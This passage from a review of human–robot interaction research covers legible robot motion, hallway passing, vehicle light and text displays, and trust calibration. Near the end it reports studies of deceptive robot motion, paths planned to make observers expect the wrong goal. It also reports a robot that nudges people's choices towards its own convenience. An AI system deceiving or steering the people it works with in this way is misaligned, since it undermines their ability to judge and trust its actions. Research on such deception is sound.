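The robot chose cups at random, so some groups may have had easier layouts than others. But the result agrees with the earlier example of three goals in a row, where a wide swing towards the middle goal made one of the other goals seem most likely. It also supports the approach of Jacquet Crétides and colleagues, whose planner exaggerates its motion only when another object makes the target ambiguous.

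### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

Liu and colleagues used legible motion to show a joystick user which goal the robot had inferred. In their simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets, which were only about 2 degrees apart as seen from the starting point. The simulation paused halfway so that participants could say whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred. They later rated how intuitive the robot was and how well they had collaborated with it, on scales from 1 to 10.

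| | Ordinary assistance | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Correctly named the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, people identified the target little better than a coin toss would. That baseline was very easy to beat, so the advantage of legible motion would probably be smaller with targets further apart.

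High legibility made the robot seem more intuitive than medium legibility did, but not better to work with. Some people found the highly legible robot too assertive. Medium legibility produced most of the reduction in steering effort, and high legibility did not reduce it significantly further.

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance raised the average rating for intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 and the rating for collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. People's average joystick input fell by 27 percent (p = .004).

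The reaches also took 12 percent longer with legible assistance, 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91 (p < .001). The test statistic was zero, which means no participant was faster on average with legible assistance. Because effort was measured as average input over the reach, the longer reaches made the drop in total input smaller than the drop in that average. Multiplying average input by average duration suggests that total input fell by about 18 percent.

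For a person who finds a joystick tiring, less steering may be worth 1.2 extra seconds. The delay would matter more on an assembly line. These figures also show the extra time a detour takes, which the tea study had removed by giving every path the same duration.

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot infers the wrong object with high confidence. Legible motion should reveal the mistake sooner, but the robot also takes more control when its confidence is high, so the user may have to push harder to correct it.

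### Motion that guides the partner's choice

A robot can also use its motion to influence its partner's decisions. *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 people who each carried an object to one of four places in a room, where a wheeled robot would meet them. The person and the robot started 5 metres apart.

A reactive version of the robot drove towards the person's current position, and an anticipatory version drove towards where it predicted the person would be 2.5 seconds later. A "proactive" version also took into account which of the four places was closest to itself. If the person seemed to be heading elsewhere, it aimed for a point between that place and the person's apparent goal, to suggest a change of plan. If that didn't work, it either went to the person's original goal or slowed down and asked them to choose.

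Bo and colleagues report that in 54 percent of trials to the two places nearer the robot, the person first headed for one of the outer places and then changed course without being asked. The robot gave way in 30 percent of those trials and asked aloud in the remaining 16 percent. The paper doesn't report how often people changed course with the other two versions, so some might have done so without the robot's hint. But people said the proactive robot influenced their decisions significantly more than the others did.

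Trials with the proactive robot took 8.3 seconds longer on average, even though the aim was to find a more efficient meeting place. At its top speed, the robot could have driven 2.9 metres in that time, more than half the initial distance between the partners. Bo and colleagues nevertheless list efficiency among the benefits. People didn't seem to mind the delay and gave all three versions the same median rating for speed.

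Half of the 14 questions about how effective the robot was showed no significant difference between the versions, but the proactive robot scored higher for contributing to fluency and proposing good solutions. Most of the seven questions testing whether people preferred it also showed no significant difference, although people found it more human-like and more conscious. The researchers concede that they did not fully confirm the preference they had predicted.

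A robot that guides a person's choice helps the pair only if its suggestion is better than the person's own plan. This robot favoured the place closest to itself, which could mean a longer walk for its partner. A motion that only shows where the robot is going lets the person judge which plan is better.

### How often the goal is unclear

In the tea study, each person had one ambiguous order with legible motion and one with predictable motion. With 18 people, the true reduction in coordination time could be well above or below 33 percent. The other experiments were also small, with 15 to 33 people in each test, and the sessions were short. The researchers created the ambiguity by putting cups or boxes close together, so their results don't show how often it would arise in ordinary work.

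That frequency matters if the robot exaggerates every movement. Suppose legible motion saves the pair s seconds when the goal is unclear, but the detour adds d seconds to every reach. Exaggerating every reach then saves time overall only if the share of unclear reaches is greater than d / s. If s is 2 seconds and d is half a second, more than a quarter of the reaches must be unclear. A robot that exaggerates only the unclear reaches saves 1.5 seconds on each of them, however rare they are, provided it can recognise them.

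Experience with the robot could change both how much time legible motion saves and how much people need it. The tea makers lost time by looking back at the robot, and they might stop checking once they had learned to rely on its signals. But people who work with a robot every day may also learn its routine and know which cup comes next before the robot moves. One participant in the tea study noticed that the order of the cups was repeating, and in his third round he needed almost no coordination time, even though the robot was using the deliberately misleading functional motion.

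## Signalling intent when people walk or drive near machines

The tea makers stood at a counter and could look up at the robot whenever they liked. Someone who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor is walking towards it, perhaps while reading a message, and has a few seconds to steer around it. They already know where it is going, because a corridor has only two ends, but not on which side it will pass, which is what they need to know.

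If the only possible goals are the two ends of the corridor, the formula for legible motion favours driving straight down the middle, as it did for two goals in opposite directions. But if the possible intents are "pass on the left" and "pass on the right", an oncoming person who sees the robot take that path has only a 50 percent chance of guessing the correct side. A robot can therefore be perfectly legible about its destination without helping people work out how to get past it.

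A robot's intent can also change during the encounter. A robot reaching for a bottle can keep the same goal, but a robot that plans to pass a person on the left may have to switch sides if the person steps that way. This brings back the problem of two partners who keep adapting to each other.

### Five controllers in a hallway

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Pranav Goyal, Andrew Stratton and Christoforos Mavrogiannis tested which intent a robot should signal. Forty-five people walked up and down a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, putting coloured stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot drove the other way. Each person met the robot head-on six times with each of five controllers, the programs that choose the robot's movements.

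One controller only moved the robot along the hallway and avoided collisions. A destination controller also signalled which end of the hallway the robot was heading for. A fixed-side controller picked left or right at random and steered visibly towards that side, whatever the person did. An adaptive-side controller estimated which side the person was likely to take and signalled the other side.

The fifth controller, Social Momentum, is also adaptive. When two walkers pass each other, the line between them turns clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on which side they pass on. The robot moves to strengthen whichever turn is already emerging.

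The table gives people's average ratings on nine-point scales, along with two measures of how the pair avoided each other.

| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Time from resolving the conflict to closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
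| No signalling | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

Signalling a side made people walk more smoothly. Their average acceleration, which rises when they repeatedly slow down and speed up, was significantly lower with all three side-signalling controllers than with the destination controller or no signalling. The controllers made no significant difference to how much people turned.

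Adapting the side mattered more for people's opinions. They rated both adaptive controllers significantly more competent than the other three. The fixed-side robot got the same competence rating as the robot that signalled nothing, even though people walked more smoothly around the fixed-side robot. One participant complained that the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style".

The destination controller did worst on most measures. People found it more frustrating and more mentally and physically demanding than either adaptive controller, and thought it more likely to bump into them. It also caused significantly more discomfort than the adaptive-side controller. People rated it the least competent, but not significantly less competent than the fixed-side robot or the robot that signalled nothing.

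Results from the fixed-side robot suggest that the robots that signalled a side did not do better just because they passed on the customary one. People usually settled on the customary side when the robot signalled only its destination (81 percent of encounters) or nothing (76 percent). The fixed-side robot chose its side at random, so it went against the custom about half the time, yet people still walked more smoothly around it.

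### Whether people understood the robot sooner

The researchers also asked people directly whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go. The answers did not differ significantly between controllers. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since everybody knew that the robot was going to the other end of the hallway.

Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for signs of early understanding in the recorded movements. At each moment, they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once that distance stayed above 0.8 metres. The person and the robot approached each other at roughly 1.4 metres per second, so with Social Momentum they resolved the conflict more than 2 metres before passing, but with the destination controller they did so only at the last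 moment.

This measure was chosen after the study, and it reflects both how well people understood the robot's movement and how much the robot avoided them. A robot that moves aside early resolves the conflict even if the person has inferred nothing from its movement. The last column of the table shows that the side-signalling robots did more of the avoiding, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a clear signal from that of a robot that gets out of the way. Some complaints about the other robots, such as "almost always in my way", could be about unclear signals or about robots not moving aside.

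### When the pedestrian is distracted

To represent inattention, the researchers put a parameter λ into the formula for the pedestrian's belief:

P(intent | movement) ∝ exp(−cost / λ)

This is noisy rationality again, with λ in place of 1/β. Suppose a movement to the right costs one unit more if the robot means to pass on the left than if it means to pass on the right. An attentive pedestrian with λ = 0.25 who sees this movement becomes 98 percent sure that the robot will pass on the right. At λ = 1 the pedestrian is 73 percent sure, and at λ = 4, 56 percent.

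According to this formula, a stronger signal can make up for inattention. If the difference in cost were four units, the pedestrian with λ = 4 would also reach 73 percent. That seems reasonable for someone who half-notices the robot, but the formula is wrong for someone who is looking at a phone and never sees the robot move.

The second study tested distracted people, but the robot did not adjust λ to them. Another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met three of the controllers: Social Momentum, the adaptive-side controller and the one without signalling. The researchers compared these distracted walkers with the attentive walkers from the first study.

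The task distracted people at least moderately. Distracted walkers rated its mental demand at 8.58 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.14 for attentive walkers, and walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11. Their acceleration was again significantly lower with Social Momentum than without signalling. It was also lower with the adaptive-side controller, but not significantly.

Goyal and colleagues expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones. They found no evidence of this, and the reduction in acceleration was similar in both groups. Distracted people also gave the three controllers similar ratings, even though they walked more smoothly with legible motion. They may have judged only that the robot was safe enough, then gone back to their questions.

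The pairs again resolved conflicts earliest with Social Momentum, 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds without signalling. Both times were longer than for attentive walkers, which is odd because distraction should have shortened them if the measure mainly reflected how soon people understood the robot. Perhaps distracted people kept further to one side.

A harder task might produce different results. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, and 91 percent of the distracted people answered every question correctly, so most had some attention to spare. The gap in acceleration between Social Momentum and no signalling tended to be larger among faster walkers, who had less time to react, but the overall test for an effect of speed was not significant.

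### Body language, lights, text and speech

A robot can also signal its next move by means other than its path. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such signals on the same four-legged robot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten clips, about 10 seconds long, of the robot turning, starting to move, passing a pedestrian or meeting one at a crosswalk. They then predicted its next move by choosing from six options, such as "Turn Left" or "Let the Pedestrian Go Ahead".

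The robot took the same route each time within a scenario, and only its signals changed. Its body language included leaning into a turn, pointing its arm, and bowing or crouching to give way. The other signals were indicator lights, short phrases on a display, and the same phrases spoken aloud.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body language | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
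| Text | 88% |

With no signal, people did about as badly as if they had guessed, but still rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. Body language tripled their accuracy and slightly lowered their confidence, to 4.2. This combination may be useful near a moving machine, because people who feel unsure are more likely to wait or look again. Average trust was highest with text and speech, but the differences in trust between signals were not significant.

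The experiment probably overstates how well words convey a robot's intent, because Cohen and colleagues made the display large and visible in every clip, and a phrase such as "TURNING LEFT" nearly repeats one of the answers. On a real pavement, people may be behind the robot, read another language or be unable to hear it over the traffic. A lean or a crouch needs no extra hardware and is visible from many directions.

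These figures also do not show how legible motion compares with text. The researchers had not optimised the body movements, and the robot's path gave no extra information. People also watched from a chair, whereas the people walking in the hallway had to change course while interpreting the robot.

Combining signals did not make predictions more accurate than the best single signal did, but two matching explicit signals produced the highest confidence, about 6.1. Confidence fell when signals contradicted each other, and it fell more when the body contradicted a light or a phrase than when two explicit signals conflicted.

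### Displays on automated vehicles

*Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) cites research by Dey and Terken that found that pedestrians mostly watched how the car moved. Explicit signals between drivers and pedestrians were rare or absent, although people often assume that the two use gaze to settle who goes first. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) likewise lists a vehicle's speed, distance and rolling motion as the main cues. Cohen and colleagues did not test gaze.

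The absence of a driver may therefore matter less than it seems to. But an automated car's movement can be harder to read. Wilbrink and Oehl (2026) point out in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* that human drivers often brake early or creep forward in ways that pedestrians understand, while automated vehicles tend to brake later and more smoothly. Slowing down is ambiguous in any case, since a car may be giving way, approaching cautiously or responding to something else.

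Designers have proposed external displays to resolve this ambiguity. A car might have a band of lights that pulses when the car is about to give way, or a panel with words or symbols. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), people felt safer and crossed earlier and more often when vehicles had such a display. One of the features they liked best was an external speedometer, which showed the speed of a vehicle whose movement they were already watching.

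Signals of intent tend to improve people's ratings more consistently than their timing. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people take the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist in virtual reality. Some of the automated cars that gave way to them had a pulsing cyan light band. Nobody had explained what the light meant, but people rated their safety at 1.62 with it and 0.64 without it, on a scale from −3 to 3. They also reported more trust and less mental demand with the light.

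The light made drivers enter the junction sooner, after 13.8 seconds instead of 15.1, but cyclists entered later, after 20.2 seconds instead of 18.8. Pedestrians' timing did not change significantly. In two of the three traffic conditions, cyclists looked at the automated cars more when the light was present, which may have delayed them.

In Colley and colleagues' scenes, the car always gave way, so trusting the light was never a mistake. Wilbrink and Oehl instead put 40 participants in a virtual street where automated vehicles approached from both sides and one, both or neither gave way. Participants saw a light band, a projection in simulated smart glasses, both or no signal. The projection showed the vehicle's path and, once the vehicle began to brake, a white line where it would stop.

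With either signal, people started crossing sooner, felt safer and found the vehicles easier to understand. The projection did better than the light band, possibly because it also showed where the vehicle would stop. Combining the two kept these benefits without increasing mental workload. The advantage over no display held across the different patterns of giving way.

External displays on vehicles often save pedestrians little time. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* mentions earlier findings that displays shorten a crossing by about a second, and suggests that this might not justify their cost. People may still come to depend on the displays. In the experiment with deaf and hard-of-hearing people in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, 24 participants said they relied mainly on explicit signals, and only 3 said they relied solely on cues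 such as the vehicle's movement.

### When people trust the display over the car

That reliance becomes dangerous when the display doesn't match what the car does. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020), 60 people crossed a virtual road in a room-sized simulator. A bright light band came on when the car was going to give way. It came on in 18 of the first 36 trials, and each time the car stopped or slowed.

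In the 37th trial, the light came on but the car kept going at 48 kilometres per hour. It was 38 metres away, so it would arrive in just under 3 seconds. Thirty-five percent of the participants walked onto the road.

For half the participants, the light had previously come on a second before the car began to brake, and for the others a second after. Those with the early light had learned to cross sooner, but they were not significantly more likely to walk out when the display failed, although the researchers had expected them to be.

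The experiment may have raised the number who stepped out, because the consent form told participants that the light meant the car was giving way and because nobody could be hurt in a simulator. Still, more than a third of the participants acted as if the light alone was enough to show that the car would give way, even though they could see its speed throughout.

By the earlier calculation of when to act on a forecast, 18 correct signals are not enough for a pedestrian to rely on a display. Suppose that crossing early saves 3 seconds and that a wrong forecast puts the pedestrian in hospital for only one day. The signal would then have to be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. But a display that failed an average of once in every 20 uses would still have about a 40 percent chance of working 18 times in a row. Glancing at the car to see whether it is slowing takes far less time than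 the pedestrian would lose by waiting needlessly or by being hit.

A display can mislead pedestrians even when it works correctly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues note that a car might signal that it is giving way when it is stopping for somebody further down the road. A nearer pedestrian could easily take the signal as an invitation to cross.

### One signal and several pedestrians or cars

A light band on an automated car is visible to everyone around the car, so it can't show whom the car is giving way to. If two pedestrians are on opposite sides of the car, both may conclude that it has detected them. A human driver who waves at one pedestrian at least looks in that person's direction.

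A related problem arises when there are several cars. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 45 people crossed two lanes of automated vehicles in virtual reality. Some vehicles displayed instructions to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), while others displayed what they were doing themselves ("Braking" or "Driving"). In the most informative trials, the vehicles in the far lane gave way but those in the near lane did not.

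When a far-lane vehicle displayed "Walk" and the near-lane vehicles had no display, the researchers classed 53 percent of people as misled, compared with 11 percent when it displayed "Braking". "Walk" sounds like permission to cross the whole road, while "Braking" clearly refers to the vehicle displaying it.

Someone counts as "misled" here if the time they spent looking at near-lane vehicles and the time they waited were both below thresholds based on comparable trials without a far-lane display. A person who took a quick but adequate glance could therefore count as misled. But people classed this way were also significantly more likely to have a serious conflict in the near lane, meaning a vehicle reached their crossing point less than 1.5 seconds after they left it.

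Giving the near-lane vehicle its own display helped only if the display described what the vehicle was doing. When the near vehicle showed "Driving" and the far vehicle showed "Walk", 9 percent of people were misled, but 47 percent still were when the near vehicle showed "Stop". People who see "Stop" and "Walk" at once must work out which instruction applies to which lane, and many apparently followed the one they preferred. Participants nevertheless rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions, so a designer relying only on ratings would choose the more misleading display.

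Displays also changed how long people waited. Without displays, people waited 11.7 seconds on average. When only the near-lane vehicles had displays, the wait fell to 7.6 seconds with instructions and 8.9 with descriptions. When vehicles in both lanes had them, it rose to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds. The extra waiting did not make crossing safer. The average gap between a person leaving the near lane and the next vehicle arriving was 2.6 seconds without displays, and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds with displays in one or both lanes.

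*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggests that neighbouring vehicles could synchronise when they give way and when they signal it. This would remove the contradiction between lanes only if every vehicle took part, and human drivers and older cars would not.

Another approach is to signal less often. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) describes a display that comes on only when the vehicle infers that its intentions may conflict with the pedestrian's. The paper reports that crossing decisions became about 13 percent more efficient and that the display distracted people's gaze less. But a dark display could mean either that there is no conflict or that the vehicle has not noticed the pedestrian. As with cooks who call out when they carry a hot pan, silence is informative only to people who know the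 rule and can count on everyone to follow it.

The white stopping line in Wilbrink and Oehl's projection avoids much of the problem because it shows what the vehicle will do and leaves each pedestrian to judge whether it is safe to cross. However, their program showed the projection only for the vehicle that mattered to the participant, and a real system would have to identify that vehicle itself. Pedestrians would also need smart glasses to see the projection.

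## Effects of predictable and legible behavior on trust and reliance

In the experiment with the faulty light band, 35 percent of participants walked out in front of a car that didn't stop. A questionnaire given just before that trial might well have shown high trust in the display, which would have made the design look successful.

Rated trust, which is how much people say they trust a system, can differ from reliance, which is what they let it do. Someone may say they trust the table-clearing robot and still carry the wine glasses themselves, or distrust it and let it take the glasses because their own hands are full. Neither measure shows whether people rely on the system appropriately, that is, when it will succeed and not when it will fail.

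### Predictability as one basis of trust

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They argue that trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, to understand completely.

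In 1987, Bonnie Muir described an ideal that Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, summarise as calibrated trust, meaning trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do. Lee and See add resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how far that trust attaches to a particular component or moment.

Muir counts predictability as a component of trust, alongside dependability and faith. Lee and See describe three bases of trust in automation: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). They place predictability under performance.

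Predictability is not sufficient for trust, because failures can be predictable. If a robot drops every wet glass but handles dry ones reliably, its partner should trust it only with dry glasses. The robot's consistency helps its partner judge which tasks to trust it with, but does not give them a reason to trust it more overall.

### Agents that miss in the same direction

*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) varied the predictability and reliability of software agents separately. Thirty people played a game in which they defended cities from falling missiles. An agent aimed the gun, but only the player could fire, and the player could take over the aiming at any time. Each player completed three 90-second rounds with each agent.

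The predictable agents tended to miss in one direction, such as above and to the right of the target, while the unpredictable agents missed in random directions. In simulations without a person, the reliable agents hit about 70 percent of the missiles and the unreliable ones about 30 percent, whether or not their misses were predictable. People also played alone and with an agent that aimed perfectly.

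| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Time the person spent aiming, per round | Workload | Trust (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 s | | |
| Reliable, predictable | 82% | 5.3 s | 9.6 | 7.82 |
| Reliable, unpredictable | 72% | 10.6 s | 11.6 | 6.28 |
| Unreliable, predictable | 60% | 24.2 s | 14.6 | 2.16 |
| Unreliable, unpredictable | 58% | 27.7 s | 15.5 | 2.17 |
| Perfect | 98% | 1.0 s | 4.8 | 10.61 |

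Predictability raised trust in the reliable agents (p = .001) but made no difference to trust in the unreliable ones. People seem to have trusted an agent more for being consistent only if it was also good enough to be useful. Predictability still reduced workload slightly with the unreliable agents (p = .047).

The results for the reliable agents suggest that the additional reliance was appropriate. People alone destroyed 64 percent of the missiles, and a reliable agent alone destroyed about 70 percent. People working with the predictable agent destroyed 82 percent, so each partner made up for some of the other's mistakes. People working with the unpredictable agent did barely better than the agent alone.

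Daronnat and colleagues measured reliance by how long people spent aiming. The shorter aiming times could reflect quicker corrections as well as a greater willingness to leave the agent alone, because someone who knows that the agent always misses to the upper right can correct it faster.

### Errors that people can learn

Users can rely appropriately on an imperfect system only if they can anticipate its mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) examines how the pattern of mistakes affects their ability to do so. The paper uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong.

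They used the same game with the AI assistant Marvin as the study of model updates, with the same payoffs. Participants gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

An agent's recommendations can be worth more when its errors are predictable, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose two versions of Marvin are each right about 80 of every 100 objects, and a player gains 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. The first version is wrong about every small circle and right about everything else, so a player who has learned this accepts only the 80 recommendations about other objects and earns $3.20. The second makes its 20 mistakes at random, so a player who accepts every recommendation gains and loses $3.20, earning nothing.

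Real systems usually fall between these extremes. The table shows the most a player could earn on average with other error boundaries. In each case, the rule covers enough objects to keep Marvin's overall accuracy at 80 percent.

| Marvin is wrong about | Most a player could earn per 100 objects |
|---|---|
| All objects that fit the rule, no others | $3.20 |
| 70 percent of objects that fit the rule, no others | $2.86 |
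| 85 percent of objects that fit the rule, 15 percent of the others | $0.93 |
| Any object, at random | $0 |

If Marvin is right in a few cases where the rule predicts a mistake, the player loses only some 4-cent rewards by computing those answers. Mistakes that the rule doesn't predict cost much more, because they occur where the player has learned to trust Marvin.

Players still have to discover the rule. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game. When Marvin's errors occurred only on objects that fitted the rule, the share of players making the best choice rose towards 100 percent over time. When errors also occurred on other objects, it stayed close to 50 percent. A lack of incentive may partly explain this, because even a player who knew the rule perfectly would have gained only about 1 cent per accepted recommendation. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring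 quarter of players to filter out careless ones, which may make learning look easier than it was.

Players also earned more when Marvin's errors fitted a single description, such as "red and square", than when they fitted either of two. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules for the errors. One player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, was then surprised by errors on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

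### Learnable errors outside the game

Marvin's players could always press a button to get the right answer, but outside the game, a person who correctly rejects an answer may not have a better one. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why an earlier attempt to teach people a language model's weaknesses had not made them more accurate when they used the model. In their own study, teaching helped people anticipate when the model would be wrong, but showed no such benefit for the combined accuracy of person and model.

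They also checked whether language models have weaknesses simple enough to teach users. On a set of school mathematics problems, they looked for topics on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 percent. Both models are now old, and two models are too few to establish a trend. But a user who had memorised all of these topics would still have had no warning of most of the errors.

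People's expectations of what should be easy for a machine might also affect how much they rely on it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams with one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so people did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth.

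Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (23 vs. 25 cents, p = .16), but they did affect how useful people expected AI to be. This is consistent with Bansal and colleagues, because people can learn "it fails on the simple ones" as easily as "it fails on the complex ones". Anthis and colleagues suggest testing errors that follow a less noticeable pattern, and expect those to reduce reliance more.

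The bids also had low resolution, in Lee and See's sense. A 90 percent chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents on average, and a 50 percent chance is worth 25. The tool's record justified a drop of 20 cents, but bids dropped by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability.

Better understanding can make people less careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. People who had read how the assistant worked understood it better and found it more usable than people who had read only what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. However, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025), operators judged the relative competence of two disagreeing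 agents more accurately and with less effort when they had a model of the team. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so it is too early to say which result is more typical.

### Trusting a car that always gives way

A person can also use a machine's predictability against it. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026), 30 people drove a simulated car while an automated car tried to merge into their lane. Each person encountered three versions of the automated car 20 times each. One made its intentions clear and tended to give way, another kept drivers unsure whether it would yield, and the third switched between these two policies.

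The median trust rating was 5 out of 7 for the clear version, 3 for the one that switched and 2 for the unpredictable one. But as drivers learned that the clear version would yield, they increasingly refused to let it in. Drivers were rating whether the car would behave safely, so their trust was well founded, but it didn't help the car merge.

The experiment can't show how much of the trust came from predictability, because the most predictable car was also the most accommodating. Mun and colleagues tried to separate the two in a simulation. Simulated drivers got as far ahead when the car was predictably assertive as when it predictably gave way, and Mun and colleagues concluded that predictability was what drivers exploited. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive whenever the car's intentions had been clear for several steps. A real driver who knows the other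 car will insist on merging has a good reason to let it in.

### Trust that a robot hasn't earned

A robot can show which bottle it is reaching for by swinging its hand to the right, but it makes the same swing whether or not it will drop the bottle. If people trust the robot more because its movement is clear, they may also trust it more with bottles it can't hold.

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a different kind of expressive behavior. In the study, 80 students took turns with a robotic dog to search a field for cubes that would help them decipher a code. The dog followed some students around and did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube, but kept its distance from others. A hidden operator also made the dog either good or bad at finding useful cubes.

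Students trusted the attentive but incompetent dog about as much as a highly competent one, and much more than one that was both inattentive and incompetent. Manor and colleagues used ratings meant to capture trust in the dog's ability to do the task, which its dancing did not improve. The ratings don't show that people would have chosen to rely on the incompetent dog to search.

A robot can also use clear movements to mislead. The formula for legible motion estimates how probable an observer thinks each goal is, so a planner can just as easily make the true goal seem improbable. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, plan such a path by minimising

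∫ P(G* | ξ(S→ξ(t))) dt

where G* is again the true goal. In the earlier worked example, the bent path raised the probability of the true goal to 65 percent. Its mirror image, which bends towards the other goal, would lower it to 35 percent before the hand turned back.

With two goals, the resulting path exaggerates the movement towards the wrong one. When the researchers asked six people and a professional animator to design deceptive paths, they mostly did the same. In tests with online viewers, exaggerated paths deceived more people than ambiguous paths, which kept both goals equally likely. Many viewers of the ambiguous paths were sure that the dot was "clearly" heading for one of the goals when it was moving straight up the middle, so an observer's confidence is poor evidence that a movement communicated anything.

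Dragan and colleagues then had 12 people play a game against a real robot. Players had to guess which of two bottles the robot would grab and take that bottle first. The robot reached straight for a bottle in two practice rounds and then made a deceptive reach. Trust ratings fell (p < .01), but people rated the robot a better opponent (p < .001). Seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them deliberately. Three of the others decided that the arm had to move that way, much as some of the tea makers found reasons to call the legible reach direct.

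Deception may become less effective as people see more of it. In a final experiment, 51 people watched a dot in six scenes, guessing its goal halfway through each and then seeing where it went. The exaggerated path fooled everyone in the first scene but far fewer people by the sixth, because they could choose the goal the path seemed to lead away from.

A dot that mixed deceptive paths with legible ones fooled people more often overall. If half its paths are deceptive, believing it and disbelieving it are each right half the time, so observers can't learn anything useful from it. By the last scene, this dot had misled people three times and informed them twice, and they still tended to believe it.

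A robot that is not meant to deceive could use the same calculation before moving, to check whether its planned path would make an observer expect the wrong goal, as some of the functional reaches in the tea study did by accident.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

The tea and hallway studies didn't test what people would do if a legible signal was wrong, so the favourable ratings can't show that people relied on the robots more appropriately.

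To show that, a study has to record separately how often people rely on the system when it is right and when it is wrong. If p is the system's accuracy, a the share of its correct recommendations that people accept, and b the share of its wrong ones that they accept, the average gain per recommendation is

p × a × s − (1 − p) × b × c

where s is the gain from accepting a correct recommendation and c the loss from accepting a wrong one. The table applies this to a hypothetical study with Marvin's payoffs and 80 percent accuracy.

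| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60% | 30% | 54% | $0.96 |
| Redesign A | 80% | 50% | 74% | $0.96 |
| Redesign B | 80% | 10% | 66% | $2.24 |

Redesign A increases reliance the most and would probably get the highest trust ratings, but people earn no more than before because they also accept more bad advice. Redesign B more than doubles their earnings with a smaller increase in reliance. A study in which the system never failed could not distinguish between the two.

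Comparisons with the person alone and the system alone are also necessary, since they showed that Daronnat and colleagues' unreliable agents did not help anyone. Participants should also have something to lose, as they do when they place bids or bets. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched a robot try to throw away a water bottle and then bet on its next attempt.

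If the person's task is too hard for them, even knowing exactly when to reject the system's answer won't improve the result. Stringham and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people to predict whether the system will succeed in each case.

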